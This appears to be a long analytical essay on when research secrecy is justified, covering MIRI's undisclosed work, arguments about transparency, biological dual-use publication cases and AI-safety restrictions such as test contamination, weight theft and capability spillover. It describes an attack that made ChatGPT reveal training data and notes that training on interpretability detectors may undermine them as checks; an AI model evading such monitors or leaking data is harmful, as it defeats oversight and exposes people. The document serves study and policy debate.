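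MIRI's largest funder, Open Philanthropy, an American foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, kept funding it after the new policy. It had given MIRI $3.75 million in 2017, partly because a respected machine learning researcher had reviewed MIRI's paper on logical induction very favourably. It gave more than $2 million in 2019 and $7.7 million in April 2020, each over two years, with part of the 2020 money coming from a private co-funder. It explained briefly in public that it saw the arguments for and against much as it had before, and that it set the amounts by combining the judgements of a committee of people closely involved in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The only detailed expert endorsement available to outsiders was still the review of the logical induction paper, which MIRI had published.

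In 2018, Soares wrote of the research programme that "none of us expect this research to die soon". In December 2020, MIRI announced that the programme had largely failed. Neither Soares nor MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. They weren't sure whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong.

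A grant can be a good one even if the project fails, since ambitious research usually does. MIRI also deserves some credit for saying plainly that its project had failed when few outsiders could have found out. But whether to fund the same people again depends heavily on which of the three possible explanations is right, and donors had no way to tell. Other teams interested in the same approach couldn't find out what MIRI had already tried. That seems to be a real drawback of the policy, and one that grew after the work ended and there was less reason to keep it secret.

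### The case against making experts explain themselves

MIRI's donors could have insisted on seeing results they understood. Two philosophers have argued that such demands do damage of their own.

Onora O'Neill argued in her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC that institutions had become much more open without becoming more trusted. In her view, deception destroys trust more than secrecy does, and openness can make deception worse. People who expect the public to read what they write may "massage the truth", and head teachers may write bland references that are useless to employers. Grantees whose reports go straight onto a website will probably leave out failed experiments and private doubts, which a funder would want to know about.

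O'Neill's observation about trust is weaker evidence than it looks, because people ought to trust an institution less if openness reveals that it has behaved badly. A funder wants to trust the right grantees, and more trust in general would not help it. O'Neill has made much the same point herself.

C. Thi Nguyen's *Transparency is Surveillance* (2022) takes her argument further. Transparency to the public requires experts to justify their actions to non-experts, who cannot follow many of the experts' real reasons. Experts therefore come under pressure to offer reasons that non-experts can follow, and this pressure distorts what they say and do. The argument depends mostly on the claim about experts' real reasons. Some take years of training to assess, even when the expert has written everything down. Others are hard to write down at all, as when an experienced paediatrician can see at a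 glance that a baby is ill.

The distortion varies in severity. In the mildest case, an expert does what she would have done anyway and invents a presentable reason for it, which was O'Neill's worry. Under stricter oversight, she limits herself to what she can defend in public. In the most severe case, she starts choosing whatever scores best and may eventually forget that she had another aim. Nguyen cites research on American law schools, whose administrators at first weighed a magazine's rankings against their other values. Within a decade, most seemed to have adopted the rankings as their main goal.

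For years, the American rating service Charity Navigator relied heavily on one number, the share of donations that a charity spent on overhead. A low figure looks efficient to a hurried donor, so charities competed to reduce it, and some cut so many staff that they could no longer do their jobs properly. Nguyen also describes a US government report that graded countries' efforts against sex trafficking by counting arrests and convictions. A country that reduced trafficking by reducing poverty would have fewer traffickers to convict, so it would appear to be failing.

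Safety researchers also have convenient numbers to report, such as papers, citations and scores on standard tests. A team that must show something by December will tend to avoid a confusing problem that could take five years, even if it thinks that problem matters more. MIRI said openly that it wasn't trying to improve measures of how robust existing systems were, because it didn't expect such work to make a truly advanced AI safe. A donor who based funding on test scores would have pushed MIRI into research it considered irrelevant. MIRI's alternative didn't work out, but the donor couldn't have learned that from test scores either.

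### How far the argument reaches

Nguyen's argument is mainly about judging whether work is good, and it is a much weaker objection to the other questions a funder asks. A funder can tell that a report is two years late or that a notebook is missing without knowing virology, and EcoHealth's officials did not have reasons for these things that only a specialist could understand.

Even on quality, the argument is about explaining oneself to the public, and Nguyen accepts that being answerable to other experts is less intrusive. A funder can therefore avoid part of the problem by having specialists review the work in confidence. Specialists can follow technical reasons, so the grantee needn't translate everything into a number, and a grantee who isn't writing for the public has less reason to hide what went wrong. The favourable review of logical induction shows that a funder can use a specialist's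 opinion of work that its own staff might struggle to judge. A specialist who reviewed MIRI's undisclosed research in 2019 might have warned funders earlier, or might have been as hopeful as MIRI was.

But donors who can't follow the research can't follow the review either, so they still have to choose between trusting the reviewers and inspecting them. Nguyen makes the same point about government regulators. Regulators sometimes go easy on an industry that may later hire them. In a field as small as AI safety, the person best able to review a project may well be the applicant's friend, former colleague, or competitor for the same grant. Reviewers who share the applicant's assumptions will also tend to miss the same mistakes.

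Nguyen acknowledges that leaving experts alone has drawbacks too. Experts whose work nobody examines can use their judgement, but they can also favour their friends, and outsiders often can't tell which they are doing. In one of his examples, the US Army Corps of Engineers spent more than a century weighing projects by experience and discussion, until members of Congress began accusing it of steering work to favoured districts. The Corps then turned to cost-benefit analysis, which reduced many different values to money. Something was probably lost, but Congress may have been right about some of the favouritism. Nguyen's cases show that simple measures distort decisions, but a funder can't judge from them whether the trade was a bad one, because they don't show how much waste or corruption the measures prevented.

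Experts also make some decisions that lie outside their expertise. Nguyen discusses COMPAS, software that predicts whether an offender will commit another crime. Its developers had to choose between different ideas of fairness, and knowing about machine learning doesn't make anybody an authority on fairness. Similarly, a virologist who does dangerous research knows far better than the people living near the laboratory how likely an accident is, but has no special standing to decide how much risk those people should accept.

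## When does publishing biological research help someone do harm?

Laboratory accidents can hurt people nearby whether or not the research is published. Publication adds the risk that someone will use the results to make people ill on purpose. That person would have to notice the work, understand it, obtain the materials, reproduce the result and then use it against people. Failing at any of these steps prevents the attack, so a paper is dangerous only if it helps with a step the attacker would otherwise have failed.

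### From a paper to an attack

Attention hazards arise at the first step, where an alarming press release may do more damage than a methods section. Charging for access does very little to prevent this, since abstracts and news stories are free. infoDOCKET's *Making Science More Open is Good for Research—but Bad for Security* (2022) relays a WIRED article that calls it naive to think journal subscriptions hold back people who want to do harm.

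Understanding a paper is harder than finding it. Scientists write for colleagues and leave out what those colleagues already know, so a novice needs a teacher, human or AI, to explain what is missing.

Publication rarely gives anyone materials directly, but it can reveal another way to get them, such as a method for building a virus that no laboratory would supply. It can also help defenders, because companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences only if they know which ones are dangerous.

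Biological results are often difficult to reproduce, even for a legitimate laboratory that can call the original researchers. A full published method saves an attacker time, and even knowing that an experiment succeeded can encourage an attempt. Publication usually helps least with the last step, spreading a virus deliberately, because papers about altering viruses seldom discuss it.

### The bird flu papers

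By 2011 the H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. That year two groups with NIH funding reported modified versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use because influenza behaves in them much as it does in humans. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam sent its paper to Science, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin-Madison sent its paper to Nature.

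In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, recommended that the journals leave out key details. National Geographic's *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance* explains that only selected scientists would get the full versions. The advice wasn't binding, but NIH agreed with it and the journals held the papers back. CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* reports that the board feared an accidental release as well as bioterrorism. The risk of accidents makes even well-meaning readers a concern, because every laboratory that repeats a dangerous experiment is another place where the virus could escape.

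The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012 to consider revised manuscripts. It voted unanimously in favour of publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 in favour of publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after further revision (NSABB, *Findings and Recommendations*, 2012). NIH attributes the board's change of position to clearer manuscripts, advice from influenza specialists, unpublished epidemiological data and security information. Fouchier's revised paper made it clearer that none of the ferrets infected through the air had died. Kawaoka told Scientific American that he thought the board had come to understand the work's value for public health (*Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*). The work showed that viruses already circulating in birds were only a few mutations from a change that could help them spread between mammals, which is useful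 to anyone monitoring them.

Six members who had seen all this still opposed publishing Fouchier's paper. Outsiders couldn't easily judge who was right, because some of the evidence that changed the other members' minds was not public.

The plan to give full versions to selected readers had also run into practical problems. In the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017), Philip Campbell, then the editor of *Nature*, asks who would hold the missing details, set the criteria for seeing them and decide who meets those criteria. A university or public health laboratory that received the details would then have to keep them confidential among its own staff and students.

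US export law made it harder to share restricted results. It largely exempts research that scientists intend to publish freely, but a scientist who agrees to restrict a result may lose the exemption and need a licence to share it with foreigners. Influenza surveillance depends on laboratories in the countries where bird flu circulates, so restricting the papers risked excluding some of the people with the best reason to read them. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February, mostly influenza researchers, had already favoured full publication after a delay.

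Nature published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012, and Science published Fouchier's in June. Both papers included their methods. No government has reported an attack that drew on either paper. This is only mildly reassuring, because even if publication had added a one-in-a-thousand chance of an attack each year, the chance of fourteen years without one would still have been about 99 per cent.

### Horsepox, toxic molecules and mirror life

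In January 2018 the journal PLOS ONE published a paper by David Evans's group at the University of Alberta, which had built the horsepox virus from manufactured DNA. Horsepox is a relative of smallpox, and the group and its commercial partner hoped to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. Critics said that usable vaccines already existed and that the work would help someone recreate smallpox, which officially survives in only two laboratories. Evans answered that scientists had long known this was possible. PLOS ONE's committee on dual-use research decided that the benefits outweighed the risks.

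The critics' argument is fairly strong because locking up the remaining smallpox samples is a good defence only as long as there is no substitute for them. But Evans had described the result to a World Health Organization committee in 2016, and Science had reported it in 2017, so people already knew the method worked when the journal was deciding whether to publish the details.

For a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, used an AI model they had been using to design medicines to search for poisons. In under six hours, it generated about 40,000 molecules that were predicted to be highly toxic, including some known nerve agents. The researchers published a short account in 2022 to warn their profession. They admitted that they had been naive about misuse, and they withheld the molecules and important technical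 details.

This withheld the part that would have saved an attacker the most work, though a competent reader could probably have guessed the general approach from the account. Nobody had made the new molecules or shown that they were as toxic as predicted. Similarly, Lynda Stuart, who runs a science fund, says in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025) that an AI-generated biological design is a hypothesis until somebody builds it. People have remembered the frightening number longer than the caveats, and MIT Technology Review Japan's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) puts the 40,000 molecules and the six hours in its headline.

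In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in Science about mirror life, with a technical report of about 300 pages. Many of the molecules in living things come in a left-handed or a right-handed form, and a mirror bacterium would use the opposite form. The scientists feared that immune systems would fail to recognise such a bacterium and that it could spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it. They thought building one was at least a decade away, and they asked laboratories not to try and funders not to pay for attempts.

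Publicizing the danger of mirror bacteria made sense because the people most likely to create one were well-meaning researchers who didn't know about the danger. Some of the scientists who gave the warning had been working towards mirror cells themselves. They could not have privately contacted everyone who might do such work, especially students who had yet to enter the field. The warning may also have given a hostile government the idea, but that government would still have to solve problems that nobody had solved, while scientists who heeded the warning could stop immediately. Publicity could not have prevented the creation of the horsepox virus in the same way, because the virus already existed by the time anyone outside the project debated it.

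### Screening preprints for danger

Journals had a chance to discuss the bird flu and horsepox papers before printing them, but biologists now often post their work on the preprint server bioRxiv, which checks it only quickly. In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of 52,713 bioRxiv preprints from 2024 and 2025 for keywords such as the names of dangerous microbes, and found 2,361 matches. They then had an AI model, GPT-4.1, score the 1,000 most recent matches from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria, three times each. The model gave 232 of them an average of at least 3 on one or more criteria.

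If the remaining keyword matches resemble the ones the model scored, the model would flag about 550 of the 52,713 preprints, or 1 per cent. The 23 per cent figure therefore does not apply to biology preprints as a whole. The team did not have experts check the flags on any large scale, so nobody knows how many were false alarms or how many dangerous papers the keyword search missed.

The team checked that the model gave low scores to irrelevant papers. Biology preprints without the keywords averaged 0.02, compared with 1.16 for the matches. However, a second AI model gave the same matches an average of only 0.19, so the share flagged probably depends heavily on which model does the scoring. GPT-4.1's scores also varied between runs, and were consistent enough to meet the usual minimum for exploratory research on only 8 of the 17 criteria.

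A preprint can score 3 because of what its experimental design implies. In one example from the instructions, a comparison of H5N1 strains in hamsters scores 4 for two kinds of danger, although public health agencies would want to know the result. Sharma and colleagues say that flagged papers are not necessarily dangerous. They also released their annotated dataset so that others could check it, but a list of papers sorted by how alarming they look is itself an attention hazard.

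### Can a novice learn it from text?

One reason to worry less about these papers is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, skill that people acquire through practice and find hard to write down. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued that even government weapons programmes with money and trained staff struggled to pass this knowledge from one team to another. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and scientists in the 1990s, but its attempts at biological weapons failed.

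Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, reply that the term "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They write for SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological threats. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but that diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. They argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills. Much of the dispute depends on that claim, which is hard to prove in public because the proof would have to describe the route.

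AI might help with either kind of skill. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, notes that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. That result did not show whether a beginner could turn such answers into laboratory work, and researchers ran controlled trials to find out.

AI models helped novices much more when the work was done entirely on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, some with AI models and some with only the internet. The novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. The AI models often did better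 alone than with a novice's help. One weakness of the study is that only ten people did all the written and multiple-choice work.

Laboratory trials have found much less benefit from AI. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory with ten employees who had never done this kind of work. That sample was far too small to detect anything but a huge effect. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without AI for eight weeks. The tasks used a harmless virus but resembled steps in building a dangerous one. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

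So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had expected success rates of about 40 per cent with AI and 19 per cent without. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied a novice's chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range is compatible with anything from a slight hindrance to more than double the success. People with AI got further through most procedures, but both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

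In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went back to the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the AI models. In the original analysis of a DNA assembly task, 56 people in the AI group appeared to have chosen the right materials, but only 12 of them succeeded, which suggested that most had failed for lack of hands-on skill. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used a workable plan in their last attempt. The AI models had often given wrong advice, and the reanalysis found that 2026 models no longer made several of those mistakes.

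This weakens the case for tacit knowledge but doesn't refute it, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed. If perfect advice had given a workable plan to all 60 people who requested materials, and they had succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate may be too high, because the people who found a workable plan despite bad advice were probably more able than the rest.

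Much of the evidence for concern comes from one organisation, SecureBio, which published both this reanalysis and the essay on tacit knowledge, and whose staff helped run the computer trial. The reanalysis was possible only because someone outside the original team could read the transcripts.

Other results also suggest that AI helps more with planning than with execution. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with some training may gain more than complete beginners, because they can ask precise questions and recognise bad answers. All these trials used models from 2025 or earlier, so they probably understate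 what AI can do now.

If more novices succeeded, attacks would not increase in proportion. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double if a future version of the trial found a fivefold AI advantage. This is an informed guess, but it makes sense if the other steps towards an attack stay difficult.

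### Does the full paper matter?

The novice trials compared people with and without AI, so they do not directly measure how much a published paper helps someone do harm. *ReproBAIT* (2026) comes closer by testing whether AI coding agents could rebuild three published biological AI tools from limited descriptions. AISI and SecureBio built the test because some developers withhold parts of their tools to prevent misuse (AISI, *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?*, 2026).

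The agents came close to the original on one tool and matched or exceeded a published measure of quality on another. No attempt clearly succeeded on the third. Giving them the full paper instead of only the abstract helped modestly with the first tool but did not consistently help with the others. For this kind of research, publishing an abstract may reveal much of what publishing the full paper would.

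However, the agents were given computing power and training data, so withholding data might work better than withholding text. Stuart doubts that too. At the 2025 workshop, she pointed out that a determined attacker could retrain a model on other data, while honest users would have a worse tool. The experiment also provides little evidence about organisms, which no coding agent can produce by running a program.

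### What silence costs

Chinese scientists released the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus on 11 January 2020. Moderna settled on a vaccine design two days later and gave the first volunteer an injection on 16 March. Delaying the release would have slowed defenders and added very little security, because the virus was already spreading and an attacker could have obtained it from a patient.

The 1918 influenza virus had disappeared by the time scientists published its full sequence in 2005, so the sequence provided a substitute for samples that hardly anyone had. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* treats this as a landmark case. Vaccine researchers also learned from the sequence, but they did not need it to respond to an outbreak. Publishing a virus's sequence can therefore be much safer when the virus is already circulating than when it has vanished.

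Secrecy also hurts defenders, because hospitals can't plan for a threat they haven't heard of and public health agencies can't watch for a mutation they don't know is important. At the 2025 workshop, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University blamed gaps in knowledge about the H5N1 virus now infecting cows on the difficulty of doing research on it. Her example is better evidence against restricting experiments than against restricting publication, since the journals did print the 2012 papers. Influenza researchers had stopped experiments like those in the papers for a year during the dispute, and the US government later paused funding for some of them.

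Smith and Sandbrink (2022), in *Biosecurity in an age of open science*, try to keep most of these benefits. They distinguish three parts of openness: access to research, the ability to verify it, and the ability to reuse it. Most biology research can offer all three to everyone. For a small dangerous subset, such as computer tools that could help enhance a virus, they suggest controlling access to code and data so that qualified researchers could still check and reuse the work.

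They also want risk assessment to begin earlier, because preprints let authors publish before a journal has examined anything. Many scientists already preregister their studies, recording their plans before they start, and a reviewer could check those plans for dangers at the same time. This would not catch unexpected results, but the aims of the bird flu and horsepox projects were fairly clear from the start. A reviewer could have raised the main objections before anyone had finished a paper that their career depended on. The most sensitive plans would have to go to the reviewer in confidence, since a public register would reveal them to hostile readers even earlier than journal publication would.

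## Which parts of AI safety research have good reason to stay restricted?

A biologist who withholds a method usually fears that a reader will use it to make people ill. AI safety researchers withhold work for a wider range of reasons, some much better than others. They may have found a dangerous ability in a model, an unrepaired security flaw, or details that would help someone steal the model. They may need to keep test questions private or honour a partner's confidentiality. They may also fear that their research would help other people build more powerful AI.

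### Dangerous abilities, open flaws and stolen models

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it described a small trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those using the model scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic published the scores, which helped explain why it had added safeguards, but kept the plans private. In Axios' *Computer science's public safety question*, which covers a 2018 debate about withholding research, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security suggests that a harmful finding may be worth suppressing if it is hard to discover but easy to reproduce. A workable plan fits that description, but a score doesn't, because a reader who knows it still has to come up with the plan.

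Security researchers who find a flaw usually tell the software's developer first and publish once the developer has had time to repair it. In 2023, researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities found that ChatGPT could reveal text from its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI at the end of August and published 90 days later. The case for delaying publication is strong when somebody can repair the flaw and is working on it. The repair may take years, as with the weaknesses that AI companies recently found in widely used cryptography. If every current AI model shares a flaw and nobody knows how to fix it, secrecy has no clear end point and keeps the flaw from researchers who might find a fix.

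A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. A thief who copies them can run the model without its developer watching. A 2024 report by the research organisation RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights and described five levels of protection, without saying which companies were vulnerable to which attack. Any company could use the list to check its defences, whereas a plan of one company's network would mostly help attackers. Preventing theft is therefore a good reason to restrict details of a particular defence, but a much weaker reason to restrict general research on how to protect models. It is no reason to restrict research on how a model behaves, even if the researchers needed the weights to do it.

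### Test questions and the FrontierMath dispute

Leaked test questions can inflate a model's score. Suppose a model could solve 40 per cent of a 300-question test without having seen the answers, but memorised 90 of the answers during training. It gets those 90 questions right, plus 84 of the other 210, and scores 58 per cent.

An evaluator can detect memorised answers by writing new questions of the same difficulty, keeping them from the developer, and marking the model's answers itself. In this example, the model would score about 40 per cent on the new questions. With 50 questions, luck could move the score by about 14 percentage points either way, so the 18-point gap from the original test would probably be detectable. If the model had memorised only 30 answers, it would score 46 per cent on the original test, and 50 new questions would be too few to distinguish the 6-point gap from luck.

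In 2024, researchers at Scale AI similarly wrote roughly 1,000 new questions in the style of a popular school arithmetic test. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new questions, although the leading models' scores barely dropped. Outsiders can rarely check for contamination directly. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on what they disclose and found that none adequately reported how far its training data overlapped with its tests.

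A private test requires trust in whoever holds the questions. In November 2024, the research group Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25 per cent of them, while earlier models had solved less than 2 per cent. Around the same time, Epoch publicly acknowledged that OpenAI had funded the test, which some of the mathematicians who wrote problems for it hadn't known.

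OpenAI also owned the problems and had access to most of the solutions. Epoch said its contract had stopped it from disclosing the relationship earlier, and Tamay Besiroglu, one of its leaders, admitted Epoch should have negotiated harder for permission to tell the contributors. OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but only verbally. Epoch was still preparing a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not see.

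In April 2025, Epoch tested the public version of OpenAI's o3, which solved about 10 per cent of the problems. This doesn't show that OpenAI cheated, because the public model differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December, OpenAI had probably let its model use more computing power, and Epoch had changed the set of problems. Nobody has produced evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems. But secrecy had kept them from nearly everyone except OpenAI, the company with the most to gain from a high score. Keeping test questions private is justified only if the model's developer can't see them either. Even then, a model that runs on its developer's computers has to receive the questions there, so the evaluator needs an enforceable promise that the developer won't keep them.

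Epoch's contract is also an example of confidentiality that went too far. Evaluators often need a company's private information to do their work, and the company can fairly ask them not to repeat it. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025 under a confidentiality agreement, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before METR could publish it. METR disclosed this in the report, so readers could take it into account. Such an agreement is reasonable if it protects specific facts. But if the company can also block an unwelcome conclusion or hide who paid, outsiders have little reason to rely on what the evaluator publishes.

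### When safety research makes AI more useful

Capability spillover is the use of safety research to make AI systems more powerful. Skilled AI developers cause it, and most of them mean no harm. *Needed* (Kosoy, 2020) called for shared guidelines on which results alignment researchers should withhold, and Kosoy explained in the discussion that the worry was the wider AI community, not the general public. This makes controlled access difficult, because the people best able to check the research are often the most able to use it to build more powerful systems. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute closed its research partly because it feared spillover.

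The longest argument about spillover concerns training from human feedback. People choose the better of two answers from a model. A second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the first model to produce answers that the second one rates highly. Safety researchers developed the method for language models because nobody could write a complete formula for good behaviour. It also makes a model much more pleasant to use, and therefore easier to sell. Critics argue that it brought in money and competitors, which sped up the development of systems that nobody yet knows how to make safe.

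Paul Christiano, who led much of OpenAI's early work on human feedback, published a defence of it in early 2023. He argued that researchers could hardly study harder problems, such as how to supervise an AI on tasks that people can't judge, until they had the simple version working. He thought that other people would have developed the method anyway, and that developers could have got similar results by training models to imitate good examples. He guessed that his own contribution had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. He also argued that holding back would have been harmful, because people would have underestimated AI for longer and progress would then have come in a more sudden jump. But he said that each project on human feedback still needed an argument that it addressed an important failure.

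ChatGPT had appeared two months earlier, and much of the disagreement was about why it succeeded. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought human feedback was almost the only important difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and compared the effect to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano answered that ChatGPT was free, easy to use and designed for conversation, and that the public would soon have noticed anyway how good these models were.

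*What just happened?*, a later essay by a former DeepMind and OpenAI researcher, traces human feedback through safety projects at OpenAI to ChatGPT, through a chatbot called Sparrow at DeepMind to Gemini, and through Anthropic's first paper to Claude. It also cites OpenAI's finding that people preferred the answers of a small model trained with human feedback to those of a model more than 100 times its size. According to the essay, the people who would have done the work anyway were mostly safety researchers at the other companies, who were also excusing their work on the grounds that someone else would do it. If three teams would each have succeeded within months of one another, each can truthfully say that it made little difference, even though the three were jointly responsible for the whole advance.

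This argument counts against the three teams as a group, but it doesn't show how much any one of them changed. The essay relies heavily on its author's memory and doesn't estimate how much later chatbots would have arrived without these teams. Its author also isn't confident that speeding up AI was bad for the world. Still, the history suggests that Christiano's guess of a few days is a poor guide to the effect of the whole effort.

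Secrecy would have prevented only part of this. OpenAI could have built ChatGPT without publishing anything about human feedback. DeepMind became serious about language models partly because Geoffrey Irving moved there from OpenAI, and he could urge his new colleagues to hurry without revealing what OpenAI had built. So the dispute is mostly about whether safety researchers should have done the work and put it into products, and only partly about whether they should have published it.

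### Spillover from looking inside models

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, a 2023 LessWrong post, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan weigh the same problem for this field. They argue that publishing brings in newcomers, criticism and academic respect, all of which are needed to solve a hard problem. But a finding can also suggest a better design or help developers improve a model faster, and they suspect that the findings most useful for safety will also be the most useful for improving models. They recommend publishing low-risk work widely, and showing work with high potential to improve models to a few trusted people first. They also warn that a few findings will have most of the impact, so publishing five minor results without harm is little evidence that the sixth will be harmless.

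Some respondents wanted to publish nearly everything. Far more people work on making AI powerful than on interpretability, so a shared finding should help interpretability proportionally more. Software tools also improve when thousands of people use them and fix small faults, which can't happen in secret. Others answered that safety and capability belong to "one tech tree", because anyone who understands a network well enough to control it can probably improve it. On that view, researchers would often learn only years after publishing a finding whether it had helped safety or capability more.

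The designers of H3, a type of language model described in December 2022, drew on Anthropic's research into how models copy patterns from earlier in a text. Doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation a standard model needs to relate its words to one another, but slightly more than doubles it for H3. In the discussion of *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, Chan replied that he knew of no case where such research had produced a lasting improvement in the best models.

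That reply is now dated, because a design called Mamba built on H3 in 2023, and AI21 Labs, Nvidia and IBM have since released models that combine Mamba with the standard design. It is unclear how much credit interpretability deserves, since some of the inventors had worked on related designs for years. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* gives broader evidence of spillover, attributing many fundamental improvements to close study of how models direct their attention.

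Companies now also use interpretability directly in training. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used small detectors that read a model's internal activity to estimate whether it was making something up, and rewarded the model for withdrawing or correcting doubtful claims. With the detectors still running, the model was 58 per cent less likely to state falsehoods than the original and did as well on standard tests. Most of that reduction came from corrections made while the model was writing, and only 10 of the 58 percentage points came from the model itself becoming more accurate.

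A model that invents fewer facts is both safer and easier to sell, so it is hard to say whether this is spillover or simply success. But if developers train a model on what the detectors report, the detectors may stop being an independent check, much as a test question loses its value once a model has trained on it. Goodfire, the company behind the work, suggests in *Intentionally designing the future of AI* that developers could train with one set of techniques and test with another. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, Goodfire's staff accept that the methods are immature and probably shouldn't yet be used on the most advanced models. There may therefore be a case for keeping some detectors private even if the research behind them is public.

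Safety methods can help people misuse AI, because a technique that makes a model obey its owner also works for an owner who wants to do harm. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) gives this warning but opposes stopping the research, since badly aligned models also hurt people. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) proposes that technical alignment papers include a short assessment of whether the technique makes dangerous misuse more likely.

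An assessment like that would also be useful for spillover. Fear of spillover is a good reason to withhold a result when the researchers can name the improvement it would allow and have reason to think others won't find it soon. A general worry that understanding AI might help somebody build it applies to almost the whole field, so withholding results on that basis would restrict most of the field's research.

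### What OpenAI learned from GPT-2

Jack Clark of OpenAI argued in the Axios article that researchers should withhold harmful work in rare cases, even though this would slow science. OpenAI tried withholding work in February 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any piece of text. It published a paper and a small version of the model, but withheld the full version, the training data and the training code because it feared that people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others and produce spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full one in November, while researchers at several universities studied the risks.

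Outsiders built their own versions of GPT-2 before OpenAI released the full model. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had one by June, but decided against releasing it after people persuaded him that a habit of caution was worth supporting. In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had recently finished master's degrees at Brown University, released a model the same size as the full GPT-2. They estimated that the computing cost about $50,000. Anyone could therefore download a substitute during the last few months of OpenAI's staged release.

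In November, OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence that GPT-2 had been misused. In a survey by its partners at Cornell University, people rated the full model's text only slightly more credible than the next largest version's, at 6.91 out of 10 compared with 6.72. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95 per cent of the full model's text, which OpenAI considered too low to rely on the detector alone. The lack of misuse may mean that the delay worked or that GPT-2 was never very dangerous. The second explanation seems more likely, since the replica doesn't appear to have caused much trouble either.

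OpenAI changed its approach with GPT-3 in 2020, keeping the model on its own computers and selling access. This let it watch for misuse and cut people off, which it can't do once they have downloaded the model. Most leading companies now do the same with their best models, and a staged release usually means gradually letting more people use the service. This protects better against misuse, but outsiders can test only the model's behavior, not its internals. When OpenAI released downloadable language models again in August 2025, it first trained a copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to estimate what a malicious user could achieve.

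### Telling a security reason from a commercial one

When OpenAI introduced GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, training data and training method, openly citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications".

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 predicts the shapes of proteins and how they bind to other molecules, including drugs. Nature published the paper in May 2024 without the code, although its rules normally require authors to share code that readers need to check the work. Scientists could use a website that limited daily predictions and banned commercial use. More than a thousand people signed a letter of protest. Roland Dunbrack, one of the paper's reviewers, said he had asked for the code and never received it.

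Nature mentioned biosecurity when it defended its decision. Pushmeet Kohli of DeepMind instead said that the company had to balance access for scientists against the drug business of its sister company, Isomorphic Labs. Days after publication, DeepMind promised to release the code within six months, and it did so on 11 November. It let academics apply for the weights but still banned commercial use. By then Baidu and a start-up called Chai Discovery had released similar models. DeepMind announced no new protection against biological misuse that would explain why the code had become safe to share. The danger may have been real, but the restrictions fit the commercial reason better.

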